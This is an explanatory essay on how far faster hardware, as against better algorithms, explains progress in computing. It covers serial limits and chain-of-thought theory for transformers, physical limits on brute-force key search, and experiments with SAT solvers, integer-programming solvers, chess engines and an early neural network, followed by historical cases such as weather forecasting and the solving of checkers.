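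The distinction has become more important since the mid-2000s, when *clock rates*, the number of ticks a processor completes each second, almost stopped rising. Intel's first Pentium processors ran at up to 66 million ticks a second in 1993. By 2002 a Pentium 4 ran at 3 billion, 45 times as fast. Ten years later the highest base rate of any production processor was 5.5 billion, in an IBM mainframe, less than twice the 2002 figure. Enthusiasts who cooled their chips with liquid nitrogen or helium reached only about 8.8 billion. The main obstacle was heat, since engineers could no longer lower the voltage enough to offset the extra power a faster clock used.

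Serial speed depends on how many instructions a processor completes per tick as well as on its clock rate, and later processors complete more. But nearly all of the growth at the top of the supercomputer ranking since 2002 has come from doing more operations at once. Japan's Earth Simulator, which ranked first in 2002, performed 3.6 × 10¹³ operations a second. LineShine is about 61,000 times as fast, although its clock, at 1.55 billion ticks a second, is only about half as fast as the Pentium 4's.

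A purely serial calculation gains much less than the figures in the table. If a method takes n² steps that must run one after another, LineShine's 310,000-fold gain in serial speed over ENIAC makes the largest problem solvable in an hour about 560 times as large, not 21 million times. An exhaustive search can use the full parallel speed because its trials are independent, but the largest problem it can solve in an hour grows by only 49 units of size.

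### Problems that resist being divided

Some calculations that look serial can be done in parallel. Adding up a million numbers one at a time takes 999,999 steps, but half a million processors could add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in 20 rounds. Theorists count a problem as efficiently parallel if, for an input of size n, the number of rounds grows only as a fixed power of log n and the number of processors grows polynomially. These problems form the class *NC*, which Johnson says stands for "Nick's Class", after the computer scientist Nick Pippenger.

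The *circuit value problem* seems to be different. The task is to find the output of a network of logic gates, given its inputs. The obvious method evaluates one gate at a time, each after the gates that feed it. An efficiently parallel transformation can turn any problem with a polynomial method into a circuit value problem. Problems with this property are called *P-complete*. An efficiently parallel method for one of them would provide one for every problem with a polynomial method. Most theorists think no such method exists, so they regard P-complete problems as inherently serial, but again nobody has a proof.

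In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue that such problems are common outside theory. One of their examples is predicting the motion of colliding particles. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed how to build a computer out of idealised billiard balls that bounce off walls and each other. A general shortcut for predicting where the balls end up would therefore also be a shortcut for running any program. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to the general problem. Most sets of moving particles aren't computers, and a parallel method may predict their motion accurately enough for practical purposes.

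An exponential amount of hardware can replace serial steps. Suppose a calculation has ten intermediate results, each 0 or 1. A machine could generate all 1,024 possible lists of these results, check every step of every list at once, and keep the list in which each step follows correctly from the one before. With 100 intermediate results, there are about 10³⁰ lists. Speed and parallelism are interchangeable in principle, but replacing a long chain of steps this way would take far too much hardware in practice.

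### Neural networks that write out their steps

The limit on serial work applies to transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gathers information for every token from the tokens before it, and a small network then processes the result. The layer can do this for all of a question's tokens at once. A longer question adds work to each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of serial steps before the first token of the answer is about the same for a question of 10 tokens as for one of 10,000.

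Theorists compare such a network with *TC⁰*, the class of problems that logic circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, the circuits may contain majority gates, which check whether at least half of their inputs are 1. These circuits can multiply two long numbers or add up a long list. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer immediately inside TC⁰.

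A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, and the whole stack of layers runs again. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove that a transformer of fixed depth can evaluate any circuit of T gates if it writes about T tokens. In their construction, each token is the output of one gate. The network stores each gate's type and where its two inputs come from. To evaluate the next gate, attention fetches the two input values, the small network combines them, and the model writes the result where later steps can read it.

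The number of written steps matters a great deal. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) compare this number with the input length n.

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| proportional to log n | at most the problems solvable with working memory proportional to log n |
| proportional to n | at least everything a finite-state machine can decide |
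| any fixed power of n | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) restates the result that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of steps. Writing out steps can therefore change what the same network can compute in principle. This doesn't contradict the rule that universal machines differ only in speed and memory, because a network that must answer immediately is not a universal machine. It stops after a fixed number of layers, and a faster chip only runs those layers in less time.

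Much of this rests on unproved conjectures. Nobody has shown that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems with polynomial methods, so fixed-depth circuits might be able to solve them all, though few theorists believe it. Li and colleagues have fully proved one part, showing that a network that rounds every number to a fixed number of digits after each operation is even weaker than TC⁰. Without written steps, such a network cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of 1s, but it can with one written step per symbol.

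The theorems also use simplified transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal let the numerical precision grow slowly with the input. To prove what written steps make possible, they also assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual way of rescaling numbers between layers. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. A proof that suitable settings exist doesn't mean that training will find them.

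To test this, Li and colleagues trained small transformers on several tasks, including one like following a ball under five cups through many shuffles. Networks that answered immediately were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among the five positions. Networks that wrote down the arrangement after each shuffle learned to solve the task. Because the written steps also gave the networks more information to learn from, the researchers trained other networks to predict the intermediate arrangements without being able to use them as input. Those networks did not solve the task. This supports the idea that written steps help by allowing more serial work, at least for small networks and steps that the researchers designed by hand.

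The cup task, which Li and colleagues call inherently serial, isn't serial in the sense used for P-complete problems. Two shuffles can be combined into one, so repeated pairing reduces 1,000 shuffles to one in ten rounds. A network whose depth grew slowly with the number of shuffles could handle them without writing anything. The task is too serial for a fixed number of layers, which is a much weaker claim than that no efficient parallel method exists.

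Liu and colleagues extend the argument to AI in general. Their *serial scaling hypothesis* is that progress on many important tasks, including reasoning and planning, requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computing. They cite experiments in which language models solved mathematics problems either with one long chain of reasoning or with several shorter attempts and a majority vote. For the same total number of tokens, the long chain did better on average across four sets of problems. That fits the hypothesis, but a majority vote is a crude way to use parallel attempts, and a method that could recognise a correct answer among many wrong ones might do better. The theory is also about problems of unlimited size, whereas a school mathematics question has only a handful of steps, which may well fit into a fixed number of layers.

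Running a network many times doesn't always add useful serial work. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from random noise and clean it up over many passes. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network inside is limited to TC⁰ and the output size is fixed, even infinitely many passes don't take the model beyond TC⁰, because the passes converge on a result and a fixed number of them gets close enough. A chain of thought is different because each token can record a new intermediate result. The theorem assumes that training has worked well, and it doesn't cover outputs that grow with the problem.

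### What physics allows

Engineers will go on making computers faster, but physics will eventually limit how much this helps with problems whose running time grows exponentially. One example is searching for a 256-bit key, the secret number that unlocks a message encrypted with a modern cipher. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. If LineShine could test one key per operation, it would test about 2⁸⁶ keys in a year. Testing every key would take it 1.7 × 10⁵¹ years, and a machine a trillion times as fast would still need 1.7 × 10³⁹ years.

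One limit is energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A search of all 256-bit keys that erased just one bit per key would need 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, roughly the lifetime output of three trillion stars like the Sun. Cooling the computer to the temperature of deep space would reduce this to the lifetime output of about 25 billion such stars.

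Other limits concern speed. Bremermann's conjectured limit is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram of computer. Using the quantum limit on operations per joule, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second if all its mass were available as energy. Lloyd's computer would need about 7 × 10¹⁸ years for the search, some 500 million times the age of the universe. But a computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit, would need less than two and a half minutes.

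*Orders of Magnitude* describes a slightly less extreme machine, the size of the Sun, in which each processor consists of a million atoms and executes 10¹⁶ instructions a second. In a million years it would execute about 2²⁶⁸ instructions, enough to try every 256-bit key some 4,000 times. The obstacle for machines this large is the energy needed to erase bits, not speed. Even in deep space, the search would use up the energy equivalent of 17 million times the Sun's mass. In theory, a *reversible* computer, which undoes its intermediate steps instead of erasing them, could avoid most of this energy use, but nobody has built one that could do a search on close to this scale.

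These figures apply only to trying the keys one by one. A quantum computer using Lov Grover's 1996 search method would need about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶, but it would have to do them one after another. At one step per tick of LineShine's clock, they would take 7 × 10²¹ years, and splitting the search among a million quantum computers would make it only about a thousand times as fast. A weakness in the cipher could help much more. In 1994 Mitsuru Matsui recovered a key of DES, then a widely used cipher with 2⁵⁶ possible keys, by looking for statistical patterns in about 2⁴³ messages and their encrypted versions.

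## Experiments that separate faster hardware from better programs

Matsui broke DES with a better method, not a faster computer. It is usually harder to tell how much a better method contributed, because programs and machines improved over the same years. But anyone who still has an old program and a working old machine can run the old and new programs on both the old machine and a new one. If progress came only from speed, the two programs would do equally well on the new machine, and if it came only from better methods, the new program would do equally well on both machines.

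### Logic problems on machines from 1999 and 2019

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran this experiment on satisfiability problems, which include 3-SAT. They took 200 problems from earlier solver competitions and allowed 900 seconds for each. The old machine was a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one was a Xeon from 2019 that ran at up to 3 GHz.

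| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The old solvers solved an average of 53 problems on the old machine. Changing only the machine raised this to 80, changing only the solvers raised it to 94, and changing both raised it to 191. The combined gain of 138 problems is about twice the sum of the two separate gains, so better hardware and better algorithms reinforced each other.

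Part of this effect may come from counting solved problems. Suppose the new machine and the new solvers each make the work ten times as fast. These speedups simply multiply, so together they make it 100 times as fast. But if the first factor of ten brings only a few more problems within the time limit and the second brings many, using both raises the count by much more than the sum of the gains from each alone.

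The solvers also gained very different amounts from the same change of machine. Siege solved 56 more problems on the new machine, but Grasp solved only three more. Fichte and colleagues report Grasp's result without explaining it. Exponential growth in running time could explain it, if most of the problems Grasp failed on needed far more time than it had, not just a little more. But siege's running time is also exponential in the worst case, so this can't be the whole explanation.

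Solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, all written in the same plain style, show how much the benefit of a new machine can depend on the method. One of them tries a value for a variable, follows up the consequences and backs up when it meets a contradiction. It solved six problems on the old machine and four on the new one. With a preprocessor, which simplifies the conditions before the search starts, it solved four on the old machine and 45 on the new one, so neither change helped by itself. Another of Knuth's solvers also records which combinations of choices led to a contradiction, so that it can avoid them later. Without preprocessing, it solved 31 problems on the old machine and 98 on the new one.

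Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware. The old solvers on the new machine and the new solvers on the old machine tie at 124 problems, counting every problem that at least one solver in the group could solve. Every run on both machines was limited to 512 megabytes of memory, so the comparison is almost entirely about speed. It also leaves out solvers that use several processors at once; including them would have favoured the new machine. The researchers chose problems that were neither trivial for the new solvers nor hopeless for the old ones, and they warn that other problems might give a different balance.

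### Integer programming from 2001 to 2020

A *linear program* is a problem of finding the best values for some quantities within linear limits, such as how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost. In a *mixed-integer* program, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of stations to build. The whole-number requirement makes the general problem at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

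In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues compared commercial solvers from the start and end of that period. They could not test every combination because the new solvers do not run on the old computers. To measure the gain from hardware, they ran the same old code on a Pentium III and on a modern desktop processor, which was about 20 times as fast. They then compared old and new solvers on the modern machine. The new solvers were about nine times as fast on linear programs and 50 times as fast on mixed-integer programs. Multiplying by the hardware gain gives total speedups of about 180 and 1,000, respectively.

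Those averages cover only problems that both generations could solve. Of 240 mixed-integer problems in a standard collection, there were 149 that no old solver could solve within 24 hours on the modern machine. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on these (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few slow cases).

More speed would not have helped the old solvers much. Twelve times as much computing let them solve only 14 more of the test problems, those that took between two and 24 hours. Koch and colleagues therefore expect faster processors and extra cores to add little to the range of problems people can solve. In practice, better algorithms made a much larger difference here than twenty years of faster hardware.

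The overall speedup on the 149 problems depends on how one counts failures. Counting each unsolved problem as if it took exactly the time allowed gives a speedup of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Adding a penalty for failures can push the figure above 8,000. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector*, a 2015 statistics paper, cites an estimated software speedup of 780,000 between 1991 and 2015 and a hardware speedup of about 570,000 between 1993 and 2015, or 450 billion together. The two periods differ, and the hardware figure is of little use for predicting how the same solver will perform on a newer desktop computer.

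The biggest gains came from reducing the number of cases a solver had to check. A solver usually starts by ignoring the whole-number requirement. If the cheapest plan then calls for 2.5 power stations, the solver looks separately at plans with at most two and plans with at least three, and it keeps splitting cases until it can prove which plan is best. For one problem, an old solver on the Pentium III worked through 28,354 cases in more than 32 hours. A new solver on the modern machine needed only one case and finished in 2.7 seconds, which was about 44,000 times as fast. For another problem, both solvers had to search hundreds of thousands of cases, and the speedup was only 57-fold.

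Better algorithms partly reduce the benefit of newer hardware, because extra processors help by searching several cases at once and better algorithms leave fewer cases to search. Koch and colleagues think algorithms and hardware supported each other more in the past. The satisfiability experiment could not have revealed this conflict because it used one processor at a time.

With linear programs, by contrast, the old solvers eventually solved every test problem that the new ones could, provided they had enough memory. In 2008 researchers published a linear program with 29 million variables. The methods suited to it needed about 256 gigabytes of memory, and nobody could solve it that year. In 2009 Christian Bliek solved it by keeping much of the data outside main memory, but it took 139 days. Newer programs on a machine with ample memory and 88 cores later finished it in 16.5 hours. Extra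 storage made the problem solvable, and faster access to the data helped produce the answer soon enough to be useful.

### Stockfish on slower and slower machines

Chess allows a finer measure than the number of problems solved. A chess engine is a program that searches positions that could arise in the game and picks the move that seems to lead to the best ones. The *Elo* system rates players by their results against each other. A player rated d Elo points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available game points, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

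In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) had the chess engine Stockfish 8 play a copy of itself that had half the thinking time. He then matched that copy against one with half its time, and so on for twelve halvings. The table shows every third step, so each row uses one eighth of the computing in the row above.

| Halvings | Positions searched per move | Elo | Loss since the row above |
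|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
| 3 | 2.2 million | 3240 | 62 |
| 6 | 273,000 | 3030 | 210 |
| 9 | 34,000 | 2716 | 314 |
| 12 | 4,300 | 1903 | 813 |

The first halving of speed lowered the program's rating by 14 points, so the faster copy should score about 52% against the slower one. The last halving lowered it by 335 points, which corresponds to a score of 87%. Doubling the speed therefore helped a slow machine far more than a fast one.

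The general trend is more certain than the exact numbers. The losses did not rise steadily from one halving to the next, even though Hippke played up to 1,000 games per step. Games between versions of the same engine also tend to exaggerate differences in strength. Stockfish versions 3 and 13 were 631 points apart in the Stockfish team's own tests, but only 379 apart on a rating list that includes many other engines. The total drop of 1,399 points is therefore probably too large.

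Commenters asked whether the flattening comes from chess itself or from what programmers optimise for. Hippke replied that developers test most changes in very fast games and that nobody tunes an engine for extremely slow machines, so some of the steep loss at the lowest speeds may be due to lack of tuning. He also added data for another engine, Houdini 3, which showed diminishing gains too. Its gain per doubling of computing fell below 70 points only above about four million positions per move, compared with about one million for Stockfish 8.

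### Ten years of hardware overhang

Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to the supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997, had a rating of about 2860. In Hippke's measurements, Stockfish 8 fell to that level between the seventh and eighth halving. Hippke estimated that a 1997 home computer would have been fast enough to run it at Kasparov's level. Actual home-computer engines did not reach that level until about 2006. This gap of roughly ten years is a *hardware overhang*, a period when the hardware is sufficient for a task but the program for it does not yet exist.

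The dates are rough. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke had estimated that a 486 processor from 1994 would be enough. A benchmark in his later study also points to a date before 1997. A Pentium from 1995 searched 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds per move he assumed, which corresponds to a rating of nearly 3000. Rewriting the engine for old processors would make it faster still.

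Limited memory could shorten the overhang. Hippke gave Stockfish one gigabyte in his 2020 test, and he acknowledges that hardly any 486 had that much. A commenter on *Measuring hardware overhang* argued that game-playing neural networks can still run with too little memory, only more slowly, because a computer can load them one layer at a time. This is true in principle, but a chess clock limits how slowly a player can run.

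A bigger difficulty is that developing a program can take far more computing than running it. Stockfish's developers accept a change only after tens of thousands of test games. By June 2026 their testing had used more than 20,200 years of processor time, according to the encyclopedia article *Stockfish (chess)*. A programmer in 1997 could have run the finished engine but lacked the hardware to refine it this way, which is partly why the program did not exist then.

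### Old engines and very slow computers

Hippke also tested an old engine on new hardware in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6, from a family of engines that won a world computer championship in 1992, lost all 1,000 games to a recent Stockfish. Rebel 6 was therefore much weaker, but we can't measure the gap between two engines when one loses every game.

Hippke therefore compared two closer versions, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much computing to match the new one. Good home computers had become about eight times as fast over those years, and an eightfold speedup gained the old version 189 points. The gap between the versions was 379 or 631 points, so Hippke concluded that hardware accounts for 30–50% of the progress in computer chess.

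That share looks too high. The gap is between two programs on comparable hardware, so it excludes progress in hardware. If the faster machine adds 189 points and the better program adds 379 to 631 more, hardware accounts for about 23–33% of the total. Even this is approximate, because the gain from hardware depends on how strong the program already is. All the games were also very fast, at 30 seconds or less.

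Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* describes a 2025 test by a chess enthusiast writing as EvilNalu, who was looking for a computer slow enough to bring a modern engine down to human level. He or she ran Stockfish 17.1 on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and gave it so little time that it effectively searched about 50 positions a second. Its opponent, Stockfish 1.0, searched 1.8 million a second on a much faster machine and played at an estimated 2850 Elo. The new version scored 36 points in 100 games, which implies a rating of about 2750. With twice the time it scored 59.5, which implies about 2900.

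So the new engine outperformed the old one while searching one position for every 18,000 the old one searched. This ratio overstates the saving in computing, since the new engine does more work on each position. The limited number of games alone also makes the ratings uncertain by about 60 points either way, and the link to human strength rests mainly on a match that another engine drew with Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. But these errors are small compared with a factor of 18,000.

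EvilNalu guesses that a 286 processor from the 1980s might search 100 chess positions a second. The machine would have far too little memory for the neural network that Stockfish 17.1 uses to judge positions, so it could not run the program even slowly.

On the fastest current hardware, the engine can search more than 500 million positions a second, according to the Stockfish project. That is five million times the speed at which EvilNalu thinks its play becomes superhuman. A person would lose to it across most of this range and so would see little difference, but the difference in strength would show in games against another engine. Starting to beat champions is in one sense a change in behaviour, but the speed at which it happens depends on how good the champions are.

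### Retraining a neural network from 1989

Speed made even less difference to the results when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt an early neural network in 2022. Yann LeCun and his colleagues had trained the original in 1989 to read handwritten digits from zip codes. It had 9,760 adjustable numbers, learned from 7,291 small images and took three days to train on a workstation. Karpathy trained his version on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast.

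Karpathy's copy of the network misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits, while the original misread 102. The faster computer clearly shortened the wait for results, but it does not explain the improvement. The original images were lost, so Karpathy used similar ones, and he had to guess some details of the network.

He then applied newer methods to the same amount of training data. Among other things, he shifted the images slightly during training, so that the network saw each digit in several positions, and randomly switched off part of the network to keep it from relying too much on particular details. These changes cut the errors from 82 to 32 but made training almost four times as long. It would have taken nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation, which would have been inconvenient but possible, so this too was a case of hardware overhang.

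More data also helped. When trained on 50,000 images, the network made 54 errors with the old methods and 24 with the new ones. The run with the old methods would have taken about three months at the original workstation's speed, so faster hardware could have improved the result in practice by making it feasible to train on more data. Karpathy thought that much further improvement would require a larger network and therefore a bigger computer.

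Karpathy also ran the old training program on an A100, a powerful graphics processing unit (GPU), and found it slower than on the laptop. GPUs are fast because they do many operations in parallel, but this network was tiny and the program gave it one image at a time, so there was little to do in parallel. Karpathy estimated that processing all the images together could make training about 100 times as fast as on the laptop, but that would change the training method.

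New methods can also run on very old machines if the task is small enough. In 2026 a hobbyist, hammer32, announced in *Show HN* that a transformer with 1,216 adjustable numbers had learned, on a 1989 Macintosh, to rearrange a short list in a fixed pattern. A computer of that time could therefore have trained a small transformer on a toy problem.

### Programs fitted to their machines

Swapping programs and machines does not fully separate the effects of hardware and software, because people write programs for the hardware they have. MapleSat19 won a major solver competition in 2019, but on the 1999 machine it solved fewer problems than the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect this was partly because it was tuned for modern hardware. A programmer who knew today's methods but had only a 1999 machine would probably have written a program better suited to it.

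The same problem affects old programs on new machines. A contributor to the forum thread *The future of computer chess* points out that early chess computers were short of memory as well as speed. More memory let engines keep large tables of positions they had already examined instead of examining them again. An engine from before that change runs faster on a modern computer but leaves most of the memory unused. In the experiment, the tables then count as a software improvement, although programmers could not have used them without better hardware.

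How much GPUs contribute depends on both the problem and the program. In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs. Researchers have since designed linear programming methods that suit GPUs, and *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025) compares five of them with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver. On one problem, Gurobi took 31 minutes and the GPU methods took three to six seconds. On another, Gurobi took seven minutes, one GPU method took more than three and a half hours, and the other four did not finish within five hours.

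Hardware also influences which ideas researchers pursue. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) writes that available machines and software tools greatly influenced progress in neural networks. An experiment with surviving programs cannot show which other ideas people would have tried on faster machines, or which good ideas they gave up because tests took too long.

The experiments show that newer programs solve particular problems with less work, but not how the work grows as the problems get larger. The running time of a solver that is 50 times as fast on today's benchmarks might grow more slowly with problem size, or it might grow at the same rate with a smaller constant factor. Researchers would have to measure running times over a wide range of problem sizes to tell which.

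Finally, all these tasks have clear rules or known answers, so people could compare programs written decades apart. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) extends this kind of comparison to systems trained on text, and notes in its survey of earlier work that algorithms have improved quickly in some fields and stagnated in others. Chess and satisfiability have attracted skilled programmers and regular competitions for decades. In a field with less competition, the best program available may still be an old one, so faster machines may account for nearly all the progress.

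## Tasks that became possible as computers grew

To compare an old computer with a new one by experiment, researchers need a task that both can attempt. The historical record also includes tasks that nobody could do until computers became faster and gained memory, often because earlier machines would have finished too late for the answer to be useful.

### Forecasts that have to outrun the weather

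During the First World War, the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson drove an ambulance and calculated a weather forecast by hand in his spare time. He started from the state of the atmosphere on the morning of 20 May 1910 and worked out how pressure and wind would change at two points. He wrote that this took him "the best part of six weeks". Lynch (1993), in *Richardson's Forecast-factory*, infers from Richardson's other figures that it took about 960 hours, or almost six weeks around the clock. Lynch thinks he more likely spread the work over two years. The results were unrealistic because of problems in the starting data.

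Richardson estimated that 32 trained people could calculate the weather at two points as fast as it changed, and that 64,000 could keep up with the whole globe. Lynch raises the second figure to 204,800, because Richardson seems to have counted only one hemisphere and left out the tropics. Even that many people would finish each forecast just as the weather arrived, and finishing in a fifth of the time would take more than a million.

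The first computer weather forecasts, made in 1950, took about as long to compute as the period they covered. Over 33 days and nights, a team of meteorologists used ENIAC to make four 24-hour forecasts for North America. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) reports that each took about 24 hours to compute. The team was forecasting weather from early 1949, so nobody needed the results by a particular time.

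The team spent much of that time handling punched cards. ENIAC's memory was so small that they used about 100,000 cards to carry results from one stage to the next. History of Information's *Jule Charney, Agnar Fjörtoff & John von Neumann Report the First Weather* quotes the team's report, which gives a total of about a million multiplications and divisions. At ENIAC's rate of 360 multiplications a second, a million would take only 46 minutes. Divisions were slower and there was other work, but the shortage of memory probably delayed the team more than slow arithmetic did. Two years later, a newer computer at Princeton made the same kind of forecast in five minutes.

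A better method was also essential. The meteorologist Jule Charney had simplified the equations to leave out fast waves that hardly affect the weather. A simulation must take short time steps to follow fast waves, so removing them allowed longer steps and far fewer calculations. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had started the project, estimated that ENIAC's calculations would have taken one person five years by hand. If people could have shared the work perfectly, about a hundred working around the clock could have calculated the weather as fast as it happened.

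*Forecasts by PHONIAC* (Lynch and Lynch, 2008) describes repeating one of the ENIAC forecasts on a Nokia 6300, an ordinary mobile phone. The main calculation took less than a second, but the forecast was no more accurate than ENIAC's because the phone used the original method. In three of the four ENIAC cases, assuming that nothing would change gave an average error about as small as the forecast's or smaller. The forecasts did better on pressure gradients, which drive the winds.

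Meteorologists use faster computers to improve forecasts by making their grids finer. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that the European forecasting centre reduced its grid spacing from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 in 2016. Doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing, so at that rate the finer grid alone would need nearly 13,000 times as much. Forecasters also run a model 50 to 100 times from slightly different starting conditions to see how much the outcomes vary. A slow computer could do the same calculations, but it would finish them long after the weather they were meant to predict.

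### Reacting in time

Many other tasks have deadlines. Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* gives the example of Japan's earthquake warning system, which must detect an earthquake, do its calculations and send a warning in time to stop trains before the shaking reaches them. An airbag controller has 15 to 30 milliseconds from the start of a crash to decide whether to fire. Dedicated electronics could already do this in the early 1970s, and faster chips have since mostly made the decision more sophisticated. Once a machine can meet its deadline, further speed usually matters much less.

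Speed also matters when a machine's output affects its next input. Suppose an autopilot measures how many degrees a boat is off course and each second turns it back by half that amount. If the autopilot uses current readings, an error of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If it takes three seconds to process each reading, it keeps correcting an error that is already gone. The boat then swings from 8 degrees on one side to 10 on the other, then 12 on the first, and the swings keep growing.

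The two autopilots differ only in speed, but one keeps the boat on course and the other makes things worse. Sandberg calls such a change in behaviour a *cybernetic feedback shift*. He adds that nothing changes if the controller and the thing it controls speed up equally, so their relative speed matters. A faster processor also helps little if the boat's rudder is slow to respond.

### Enough memory to solve checkers

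Checkers, or draughts, has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. In 1989 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta set out to find what happens when both players play perfectly. Schaeffer (2007) called the attempt naive, given the number of positions and the computers of the time.

Part of the work was to build databases of endgames by working backwards. The program starts with positions in which the player to move has lost. A position is a win if the player can move to one that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move gives the opponent a win. The program repeats these rules until it can settle no more positions, and the rest are draws. The program needs a lot of storage because it keeps looking up positions it settled earlier. A separate search works forward from the start of the game until it reaches positions in the databases.

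The team's first databases covered all 444 billion positions with up to eight pieces and took up 5.6 gigabytes. Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues recall that 32 megabytes counted as a lot of memory in the early 1990s, and that one-gigabyte disks were new and very expensive. Schaeffer suspended the project in 1997 because, according to IEEE Spectrum, he thought computers lacked the speed or memory to go further. When he resumed it in 2001, newer machines took about a month to rebuild the databases that had previously taken years.

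By 2005 the team had also finished the ten-piece databases, which contain 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) reported that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

The comparison between a month and several years only roughly measures the gain from hardware. Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues say the team finished the eight-piece databases in 1993, the University of Alberta's *Project Milestones* gives 1994, and IEEE Spectrum gives 1996. The first attempt also included writing and testing the program.

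Even the final databases held less than one ten-millionth of all checkers positions. The proof could skip most of the others because showing that a player can at least draw requires finding only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. The solution therefore depended on a method that avoided nearly all the work as well as on larger machines. There was no deadline, so a computer from 1997 with enough disks could have finished eventually.

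More computing did less to improve the quality of play. Chinook, the team's playing program, was already beating the best human players in the mid-1990s. ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* reports that Chinook played better when it searched 19 half-moves ahead than when it searched 21 or 23.

### Searching for keys and for chess moves

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a DES-encrypted test message in 56 hours by trying one key after another. Its machine cost less than $250,000 to build and tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that rate, checking all 2⁵⁶ keys would have taken a little over nine days.

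Unlike Matsui's attack four years earlier, this search needed no new mathematics. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had described such a machine in 1977, at an estimated cost of $20 million. This is one of the clearest historical cases of better hardware alone making a task practical, although the hardware could do only this task. A longer key easily makes the task impractical again. A 128-bit key makes the search about 5 × 10²¹ times as long, far more than the whole gain in speed from ENIAC to LineShine. As Sandberg points out, a key only has to resist attack for as long as the secret matters.

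IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in May 1997, also relied on special chips. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) reports that Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and looked an average of 14 half-moves ahead. A chess program on an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so matching Deep Blue's speed would have taken about 3 trillion instructions a second.

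Kasparov said he saw an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue's play. Its builders attributed its play to a large collection of openings and endings, scoring rules they had tuned with grandmasters, and above all speed. Kasparov and the builders agreed on how well it played, but not on whether this was a new kind of performance. Hippke found a hardware overhang in chess, meaning that better software could have played as well on slower computers, which suggests that speed was less important than it seemed in 1997.

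### Steady gains from exponential growth

Thompson and colleagues looked for a general pattern in five fields: chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding (predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence) and oil exploration. For each field, they collected records of performance and computing power, and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope of the line is the gain in performance associated with a tenfold increase in computing power. They also calculated how much of the variation in performance the line accounts for.

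| Field | Gain with ten times the computing | Variation in performance explained | Variation in changes explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 24% |
| Temperature, 3 days ahead | error 0.33 °F smaller | 94% | 37% |
| Temperature, 7 days ahead | error 0.30 °F smaller | 73% | 3% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 18% |

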